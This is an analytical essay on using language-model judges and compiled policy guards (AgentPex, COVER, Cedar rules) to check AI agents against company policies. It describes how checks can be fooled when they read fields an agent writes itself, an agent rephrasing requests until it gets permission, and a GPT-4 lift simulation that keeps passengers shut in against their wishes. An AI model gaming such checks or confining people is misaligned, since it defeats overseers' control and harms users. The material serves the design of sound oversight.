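Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 models released in 2024 and 2025 for amounts instead of ratings. The 25 questions included how many hours' notice a landlord should reasonably give before entering a flat. About half of the people gave the ideal amount instead of the reasonable one. Each model answered every question 20 times.

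| Reasonable amount | Median answer from people | Median answer from models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Ban on working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgment well overall and that no average is "wildly divergent". The last row, on detention, is hard to reconcile with that, because a randomly chosen model answer was higher than a randomly chosen human answer 94% of the time. The researchers also report, as a preliminary finding, that the models tend to favour governments and companies more than people do. A model that grades how a company's agent treats customers may therefore be more forgiving than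 the customers.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's on most questions. On the landlord question, nearly all their answers were 24 hours, a figure familiar from leases and some American state laws. For a permit to hold a demonstration in a park, the models' answers clustered at $50, while half of people's answers were at least $75 from the human median. Patel and colleagues say that the models treat a legal standard like a rule. The questions included no facts about the particular landlord or park, and the prompt told the models not to explain their reasoning, so answers about real cases might vary more.

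This bunching may differ from the split verdicts that He and colleagues found because the tasks differed. Patel and colleagues asked for familiar quantities, whereas He and colleagues asked models to apply abstract values to conversations that were often unrelated to them. A judge of "reasonable effort" could show either pattern. If it has learned a standard number, say three attempts, it will grade consistently by that number, and the retailer will have a proxy rule that nobody wrote down, tested or announced to staff. The retailer can look for such a rule by giving the judge invented traces that differ only in the number of attempts and seeing where the verdict changes.

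### What agreement is evidence of

A company usually wants to know whether a judging model's verdicts are correct under its policy, and high agreement with another model or with a survey doesn't establish that. If two models agree highly, the verdict doesn't depend much on which of them the company uses. High agreement with a survey shows that the judge tends to reach the same verdicts as the people surveyed.

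Suppose a retailer's reviewers discuss 100 closed cases and fail 20 for lack of reasonable effort. Two judging models fail the same eight cases, and five of these are among the reviewers' 20. The models agree with each other every time. Each also agrees with the reviewers on 82 cases, but a program that passes everything would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

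`κ = (o − c) / (1 − c)`

Here o is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side fails a case. In the example, o is 0.82 and c is 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.752, so κ is 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models catch only a quarter of the closures that the reviewers fail.

The comparison assumes that the reviewers are right, but for a vague standard that depends on who has the authority to settle its meaning. In Arbel's negligence experiment, people cared more about whether a precaution was common than whether it was worth its cost, while legal textbooks teach the opposite. The models were more sensitive to cost than people were, which is an error if the authority is public opinion and an improvement if it is the textbook. Arbel also quotes the judge Learned Hand, who held that some precautions are so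 important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Similarly, if most call centres give up after one email, a judging model that reproduces ordinary practice would pass an agent that does the same, even if the retailer meant "reasonable effort" to require more. The retailer therefore has to decide whose verdicts count before it compares judging models.

### A judge on the airline's policy

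*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) applies judging models to complete operating policies. Its system, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and judging models to score the agent's trace from 0 to 100 against those rules. Sharma and colleagues ran it on 424 traces from τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini as the agents.

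In one airline trace, a customer with several flights on the same day asks the agent to cancel two duplicate bookings. The agent does so, and τ²-bench gives it full marks because the final database is correct. AgentPex gives it 85, flagging four remarks as subjective or overly polite, including the comment that her itinerary "now makes more sense". It also flags four messages that combine a tool call with a reply to the customer, and the agent's failure to look up the bookings again after cancelling them.

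These complaints differ greatly in quality. The policy explicitly forbids combining a tool call with a reply, and a short program could count such messages without a judging model. The comment about the itinerary is open to interpretation, because a reader might take it as a plain statement that the flights no longer overlap. The missing lookup was a step in a plan that a language model wrote for the task. Sharma and colleagues defend the lookup because a tool call can fail without an error message. That is a sensible precaution, but the agent lost marks for departing from a plan it had never seen.

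The extraction step adds uncertainty before any judging begins. For this trace, AgentPex produced 68 rules on the agent's output and 36 on the order of its actions, while the two teams that had audited the airline's policy by other means counted totals of 43 and 51 requirements. One extracted rule forbids cancelling a reservation straight after sending a certificate. The stated reason, that a refund must follow verification, doesn't explain the ban. Because a model extracts the rules afresh for each trace, two traces from the same agent may also be judged against different lists. AgentPex requires no human labels, so it is practical to run on thousands of traces, but its scores alone can't show whether the airline's managers would agree with them. A judge can go wrong even on a rule with a clear answer, as Kang and colleagues' verifier did when it rejected a plain "Yes, I confirm".

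### Learning the standard from the score

The missing lookup is a small example of the problem that got Montana's speed law struck down. An agent graded by a standard finds out exactly what the standard required only when somebody judges its conduct. An agent is worse off than Stanko in one respect, because a driver who gets a ticket can slow down the next day, while an agent usually starts each conversation with no memory of the last. A bad grade therefore changes nothing until a developer edits the agent's instructions or trains it further. If the developer trains it on one judge's verdicts, the agent learns that judge's reading of the policy, including any stock figure the judge has picked up.

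Publishing graded examples helps. Courts make standards more predictable by following earlier decisions, and He and colleagues note that constitutional training largely lacks an equivalent. A retailer could add a dozen past closures to the policy, each with a verdict and a sentence of explanation. These would guide the agent in similar cases, but they would also lengthen the instructions, and someone would have to keep them consistent.

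Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, propose a more radical answer. They expect lawmakers to state a broad goal and leave machines to translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". They call these commands micro-directives, and a person facing a legal choice would receive the one for that situation. Stanko would have seen a speed limit on his dashboard that took account of the frost damage, the hills and his brakes, instead of having a duty to drive reasonably. Casey and Niblett claim that this would provide the benefits of rules and standards without the drawbacks of either.

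A retailer can already have its agent send the trace to a judging model before closing a case, to assess whether the agent's effort has been reasonable. The model might return a directive to phone once after six o'clock and then wait two days. This gives the agent notice of what is required, and a program can check afterwards whether it complied, because the directive works as a trace predicate for that one case. The judging model still interprets the rule at run time, but before the agent acts instead of after.

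This solves the notice problem only if the grader accepts the directive. If the retailer uses one model to advise and another to grade, and they disagree on 10% of 20,000 closures, up to 2,000 could fail even though the agent followed the advice. The retailer should therefore grade the agent on whether it followed the directive, and separately have people check a sample of the directives. It should also send the adviser the whole trace instead of the agent's summary, and log repeated requests. Otherwise an agent could keep rephrasing its question until it got permission to close the case.

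A directive also guides only one agent in one case, so customers can't plan around it in advance as they could with a published rule. They can't easily tell whether the retailer treats them like other customers, because that requires comparing directives across many traces. In *The Death of Law?*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) examine, out of concern for the rule of law, proposals for personalised norms of this kind and the argument that they would work more efficiently than crude general laws.

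Other writers doubt that rules and standards will disappear. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that better legal search and prediction make standards less uncertain, which encourages lawmakers to use more of them. On that view, the retailer can keep "reasonable effort" in its policy and give its agent a good forecast of the verdict. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* is more sceptical about putting law into software, and notes that past attempts to replace all standards with rules have failed.

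Developers of general-purpose models face the same choice on a larger scale, since nobody can write a rule for every request a model may get. Many of the principles that He and colleagues list from constitutional training require judgment. One is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Open wording lets people with different views agree on a text and apply it to situations they didn't foresee. He and colleagues accept these advantages but argue that open wording works in legal systems because agencies clarify laws and courts can correct a bad reading.

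In their example of what can happen without such safeguards, GPT-4 operated a simulated lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 reasoned that confining them would do less harm than letting them out, and it kept the doors shut. After 16 simulated hours, one passenger was in tears and GPT-4 still kept the doors shut, though by then it proposed telling the building's management.

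## Models asked which rules a fixed check can settle

A rule that a few lines of code can check doesn't need a judging model, so somebody has to sort the rules first. Hong and colleagues sorted the airline's requirements by hand, and DeYoung and colleagues did the same for the HIPAA clauses. A bank whose agent must follow thousands of regulatory requirements would rather have a model sort them. Rhodes (2026) tested this approach in *Not Self-Decidable* and concluded that no single model can reliably sort real regulations or an agent's own rules.

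The two possible sorting mistakes have different consequences. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment, while checking the deadline is arithmetic on two timestamps. If the sorter assigns "material" to code, the program passes every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody assesses whether the firm complied. Rhodes calls this over-claiming. If the sorter assigns the deadline to a judging model, the firm pays for a model call to compare two dates, which is under-claiming. Over-claiming is harder to notice because the result looks like compliance, whereas under-claiming adds to the firm's bill. Sending hard cases to a person doesn't catch over-claiming, because the program returns a definite answer without flagging the case as hard.

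### Agreement on clear cases only

Rhodes used 832 conditions from six sources. Two sources were clear by design. One had instructions such as word limits, which a program can verify, and the other had open-ended questions whose answers need a judge. The remaining four were the EU AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, the rule set of a deployed credit agent, and a synthetic set with known answers. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) labelled each condition as checkable by a fixed procedure or as needing judgment. Including the variations described below, this took about 22,000 model calls.

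On the clear cases, Cohen's kappa between pairs of models was 0.92 to 0.99, close to perfect agreement. On the 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA, it fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. For comparison, Rhodes cites field trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5, in which kappa for six diagnoses was between 0.20 and 0.39.

The lowest figure can be reconstructed from the counts. GPT-4o labelled 41 of the 231 conditions checkable and Llama labelled 145, with 39 in common. They gave the same label to 123 conditions, or 53.2%. Given how often each model answers "checkable", chance alone would produce 41.8%, so

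`κ = (0.532 − 0.418) / (1 − 0.418) ≈ 0.20`

Even if Llama had also chosen all 41 of the conditions GPT-4o chose, kappa would have been at most 0.23. The two models therefore nearly agree about which conditions are the safest to automate, and differ mostly in how many they include.

A company can't solve this by choosing the most cautious model. GPT-4o wrongly classed only one of the 78 regulatory conditions that needed judgment as checkable, but it also sent 74% of the checkable conditions to a judge. Opus sent 54%. Sonnet and Llama tended toward the opposite error, classing 22% and 37% of the conditions that needed judgment as checkable.

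These opposite tendencies may depend on how the text is divided. One person sorted 53 whole FINRA rules, which usually contain several conditions each. All four models were too cautious by comparison, missing 45% to 85% of the rules the person had marked as checkable.

Rhodes also wrapped borderline conditions in neutral wording that left their meaning unchanged. GPT-4o changed its label on 44% of them, compared with 7% of the clear ones, and Opus on 33% compared with 5%. Sonnet and Llama showed no such gap on this test. Rhodes takes the pattern as evidence that the models are unreliable, and argues that appropriately uncertain models would have hedged. But the prompt forbade hedging, so an uncertain model could not express its doubt. The changed labels are better evidence of uncertainty, because a model with a settled view of a condition would probably keep it when the framing changed.

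People seem to do better. In *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025), pairs of annotators judged whether each of 427 rules from policy documents was testable, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.76. "Testable" is broader than "checkable by a fixed procedure", since the evidence may include an attestation. That helps explain why their pipeline tagged 86% of the rules it took from the HIPAA Privacy Rule as testable, while Garg and colleagues expected a program to settle every atom in only a fifth of the HIPAA clauses.

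### Erring together on an agent's own rules

The credit agent's rule set supplied 73 conditions, 24 of which needed judgment. Every model over-claimed more often on these than on the regulations.

| Model | Over-claims on regulatory text | Over-claims on the agent's rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation (added later) | 41% | 92% |

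The 6% for Opus follows from other figures in the paper. GPT-4o was the most cautious model on the regulations but over-claimed the most of the original four. Rhodes suggests that an agent's rules look mechanical because they name database fields. For example, a condition that mentions `customer_consent_logged` looks like a lookup.

Several models can be combined by automating only the conditions that all four label checkable. On the regulations, this selected 33 conditions, of which 32 were checkable, but it found only a fifth of all the checkable ones. On the agent's rules, it selected 41 conditions, seven of which needed judgment. Requiring agreement filters out mistakes that only some of the models make, but all four can still make the same mistake.

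The fifth model in the table has 14 billion parameters and was trained to reason before it answers. Adding it left the unanimous sets unchanged, as Rhodes had predicted. The prediction was fairly safe, because a model that labels 96% of the agent's rules checkable can remove few rules from those sets.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain because 20 of the 24 conditions that needed judgment came from rules that the rule set marks for grading by both code and a judge. If those 20 count as checkable, only four conditions needed judgment. GPT-4o wrongly said a fixed check could settle three of them, and Opus wrongly said so for one.

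### A longer definition

The models may have disagreed because they lacked a proper definition of "checkable", so Rhodes wrote a longer prompt with a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. The share of conditions on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34% on the AI Act and from 52% to 32% on FINRA. It stayed at 33% on the agent's rules, because the models began to agree on 12 conditions and to disagree on another 12.

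The longer prompt brought the models to agreement on 71 regulatory conditions, but they agreed on the right label for only 41 of them, or 57.7%. Where the models had agreed without it, they were right 88.8% of the time. The 71 conditions were harder, so Rhodes also scored the majority vote on them under the short prompt, which was right 49.3% of the time. The longer prompt therefore helped a little, but answering "checkable" every time would have been right 74.6% of the time. In 29 of the 30 mistakes, the models had agreed to send a checkable condition to a judge.

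Rhodes then replaced the eight examples with eight equally correct ones. Accuracy on the newly settled conditions rose to 75.9%, and about a third of the settled conditions changed. An author can't know in advance which set of examples will work better. As with the specification for the West Point students, closer agreement didn't show that the shared reading was right.

### A reference judge with the same habits

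Rhodes next tried to test each label with a program. A model wrote a check for the condition and ran it on example cases alongside a reference judge, another language model. If the check and the judge agreed on every case, the condition counted as checkable. This test accepted 43 of 173 AI Act conditions, of which 34 (79.1%) were actually checkable.

The score was misleading because the judge had given the same verdict on every case for 16 of the 43 conditions, so a program that always returned that verdict would have matched the judge. Of the other 27 conditions, 18 (66.7%) were checkable. Choosing at random among the conditions whose verdicts varied would have produced 62.2%.

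If a retailer's judging model always takes "reasonable effort" to mean three contact attempts, a program that counts to three will match its verdicts every time. The test will then indicate that code can settle the rule, even though the rule is vague and only the model's way of applying it is easy to imitate.

Rhodes grouped the checks by how well they matched the judge on a first set of cases. Agreement on new cases rose steadily across the groups, from 29.6% to 76.7%, while the share of conditions that were truly checkable was 55.6%, 75.0%, 62.8%, 62.3% and 79.1%. (The paper describes four groups but lists five shares.) The first share is the lowest and the last is the highest, so Rhodes's claim that the share "moves nowhere" is too strong. But it did not rise steadily, and the last figure equals the 79.1% that the constant verdicts inflated.

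The same objection applies to part of Rhodes's own scoring. For the AI Act and FINRA conditions, the "correct" labels came from a language model that read the text of the rules. The 57.7% therefore measures agreement with another model, the kind of evidence Rhodes says can't certify anything. The kappas don't use these labels. For the credit agent, the correct labels came from the grading method recorded in its rule set, so the finding that the models err together is better supported, though it is based on fewer conditions.

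### The four gates of COVER

Rhodes's alternative, COVER (for "corroborate-then-verify"), uses the models' labels only to choose which conditions to try first. A model then writes a check for each condition. To run the check, a model reads the record and fills in named slots, and a rule in code turns the slots into a pass or a fail. The check must get through four gates. If it fails a gate, crashes or needs a field that the record lacks, COVER sends the condition to a judge.

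| Gate | What it requires | An invented check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The code does more than repeat one slot | "Pass if *disclosure_adequate* is true", which leaves the whole judgment to the model that fills the slot |
| Groundedness | The slots come from fields that the agent can't write | "Pass if the agent's note is dated before the loan" |
| Sensitivity | Changing a slot can change the result | "Pass if the loan was approved or was not approved" |
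| Invariance | The result stays the same when a program rewords the record | A check whose slot *customer_agreed* flips when the transcript gets a new heading |

The second gate matters most for agents. One of the credit agent's rules is "MUST NOT set customer_consent_logged=True without explicit consent". An obvious check would pass a run if the field is true. Three invented runs show what that check does.

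| The customer's reply | What the agent writes in the field | Did it obey the rule? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you can run the credit check" | True | Yes | Pass |
| "I'd like to think about it" | True | No | Pass |
| "Yes, you can run the credit check" | Nothing | Yes | Fail |

The check passes the only violation and fails a harmless omission. It reads a field that the agent fills in, so it tests whether the agent claims to have consent. COVER rejects the check regardless of how many models labelled the condition checkable. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) applies a similar principle in a system that compiles policies into guards. The guards use facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, not from the agent's own statements.

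The field can serve as evidence if the company adds a button like the airline's, has its software set the field, and gives the agent no permission to change it. Otherwise a person or a judging model has to read the reply. COVER's slots still require this reading, because a model that fills a slot from free text is interpreting the record at run time. The check as a whole is therefore not a trace predicate, even though its final step is code.

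Rhodes tested COVER on the credit agent's 73 conditions, using 36 invented records. COVER admitted 20, of which 17 (85%) were checkable. Unanimity had admitted 41, of which 34 (83%) were checkable, so COVER was hardly more precise and automated about half as many conditions. COVER rejected five of the seven conditions that the four models had wrongly agreed were checkable, but a filter that admits half as many conditions would reject three or four of them by chance. Rhodes reports that COVER missed its target, which was to beat unanimity's precision while automating a similar number of conditions.

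Some faulty checks can pass all four gates. One of the credit agent's obligations contains three requirements, but its check covers only one. Rhodes also tried rejecting checks when a model filled their slots differently across five readings of the same record. This separated checkable conditions from the others no better than chance. For example, a model asked whether the agent had given advice on restructuring a debt gave the same answer every time, although the question calls for judgment.

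Rhodes, the paper's only author, works at a company, Confidential Core AI. The credit agent's rules come from 20 families in one product, and the error rates on them could be off by more than 15 points in either direction. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the provider has since retired the version of Sonnet that Rhodes used. The newer model over-claimed more, but it is small and distilled, so it is weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. The point about consent doesn't depend on these limitations, because a better model would still be reading a field that the agent wrote.

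### A medical policy in Cedar

Anyone who compiles a policy into code has to decide which of its rules a fixed check can settle. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) automated this work for the 88-rule medical-records policy that Hong and colleagues had generated. Hong and colleagues had coded 23 guards for that policy by hand. Mondl and colleagues, who work at Sondera, a company that publishes guard software for agents, translated the policy into Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) in which each rule permits or forbids a type of action.

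The pipeline derives a list of valid tools and arguments from the tool definitions. Gemini 3 Pro then writes candidate rules. A conventional program rejects rules that contain syntax errors, refer to things that don't exist, conflict with each other or can never apply. Gemini retries up to three times. A second model then compares the rules with the original text. At run time, the Cedar engine checks each tool call without a language model.

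AWS already sells a version of the first step. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a service that converts plain-language policies to Cedar. AWS gives a $500 refund limit as an example in its documentation and tells users that policies "must be clear and unambiguous", so customers have to sort their rules before using the service.

Mondl and colleagues say their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 guards do, but they give no count. The published code contains 39 prohibitions. Twenty cite the program code of Hong and colleagues' medical-records server, from which Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed them. The other 19 cite 17 passages of the policy. The claim could still be true, because one passage can contain several of the 88 rules, but the code alone doesn't establish it.

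Comments in the code explain that rules on how the agent talks, reasons about a case or refuses misuse have no Cedar version because they would need a model to read the agent's messages. Most of these exclusions look right. But the code turns the policy's standard of retrieving only what is needed into a limit of 50 results per query. According to the comments, legitimate queries typically request ten or fewer, yet the limit fired 139 times.

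Cedar does not store the conversation, so a separate program reads the earlier messages and sets flags for the rules to use. One flag records that the customer asked for urgency, based on words such as "rush", "hurry" and "expedite". Another records that somebody reviewed the patient's allergies, based on words such as "checked" and "none". These patterns could easily match "there's no rush" or "I haven't checked", so Cedar may apply a rule correctly to a wrong flag.

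### Blocking nearly every write

Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the medical agent through their Cedar rules. The runs used three versions of the tools (general web requests, specific tools, and specific tools with the 23 guards) and two sets of tasks, one ordinary and one designed to provoke violations.

| Tasks | Tools | Runs blocked | Runs with a write attempt | Of those, blocked |
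|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 | 89 |
| Ordinary | Specific tools | 173 of 300 | 84 | 79 |
| Ordinary | With guards | 167 of 300 | 86 | 85 |
| Provoking | Web requests | 36 of 50 | 34 | 34 |
| Provoking | Specific tools | 41 of 50 | 33 | 33 |
| Provoking | With guards | 42 of 49 | 32 | 32 |

Mondl and colleagues present these figures as a sign of broad coverage. They say their block rate is consistently higher than the violation rate Hong and colleagues measured, but it is lower in both rows for web requests (30% against 39%, and 72% against 78%).

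The high rates are weak evidence that the rules are faithful to the policy. The Cedar rules blocked 352 of the 358 runs that tried to change a record, but a single rule forbidding all changes would have blocked all 358, and a hospital couldn't use it. None of the 300 ordinary tasks tests for violations, and the agent completed 67% of them, or about 201, with the hand-coded guards on. If Mondl and colleagues replayed the same runs, at least 68 must have both completed the task and been blocked, because the 201 completed runs and 167 blocked runs add up to 68 more than 300.

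Some of those blocks may be correct, because an agent can complete a task without restating the patient's identity and getting a confirmation before each change, as the policy requires. Two Cedar rules enforce this requirement, and both read the same flag, which is why each fired 416 times. If the program that sets the flag fails to recognise a valid confirmation, both rules block a legitimate change. Mondl and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

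Other blocks are harder to defend. The policy lets the agent mark an order as urgent only if the user asked for urgency. A rule transcribed from the server code requires any order that states a priority to be marked "stat", the medical term for immediately. Together, the two rules block a routine order whether the agent marks it "routine" or "stat", so it passes only if the agent leaves the priority out. The server's rule fired 280 times.

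Mondl and colleagues also say that a run without a write attempt can't be blocked. But in the third row of the table, only 85 of the 167 runs Cedar blocked contained a write attempt. The other 82 must have broken rules on reading, such as the limit of 50 results, or on what to do after an error. The rule on errors forbids any tool call after one has failed. In a live conversation, this could stop the agent from using its tools again, since no later call could succeed and clear the error flag.

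Yu and colleagues found the same kind of deadlock in their raw output. A model had turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two authentication tools. To find rules that block legitimate work, they replay the rules over runs that completed the task without a guard. In development, one rule blocked 95.9% of the calls it covered in such runs, which marked it for repair. This test isn't conclusive either, because a run can pass a benchmark and still break the policy, but it provides the comparison that the Cedar figures lack.

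A more direct measure is the share of correct calls that a guard wrongly flags. *Think Before You Act* (2026) reports it for policy code that a model wrote for the airline agent. The model revised the code after seeing up to 16 alarms the code had raised and the records behind them. After this revision, the share of correct changes wrongly flagged fell from 11.3% to 1.4% on tasks the model had not seen.

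### "Purpose must be patient care"

The medical policy allows the agent to use health information only for patient care. Some tools take an argument called `purpose`, and the Cedar rule forbids a call if that argument is present and is anything other than exactly "patient care". The rule rejects "Patient care" with a capital letter, and also "treatment", which most readers would accept. According to AWS's *Limitations*, Cedar can match text only with simple wildcards, which helps explain why the test is so literal. The rule doesn't block calls to tools that lack the argument.

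This check has the same weakness as the one on the consent field, because the agent fills in the argument itself. An agent that opens a record for a marketing list passes if it writes "patient care". The rule fired twice in all the replayed runs, which shows that the agent rarely wrote anything else but not why it opened the records. Automation didn't cause the weakness, since the comments cite a hand-written check on the same argument, and that check differs only in ignoring capitalization.

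COVER's second gate should reject this check, because its only input comes from the agent. A rule that ties access to an upcoming appointment would pass that gate if the date came from the clinic's booking system, which the agent can't edit. But the rule would still block a nurse asking about a patient who has just phoned with chest pain. The clinic could add incoming calls to the permitted grounds, as long as the telephone system, not the agent, logs them.
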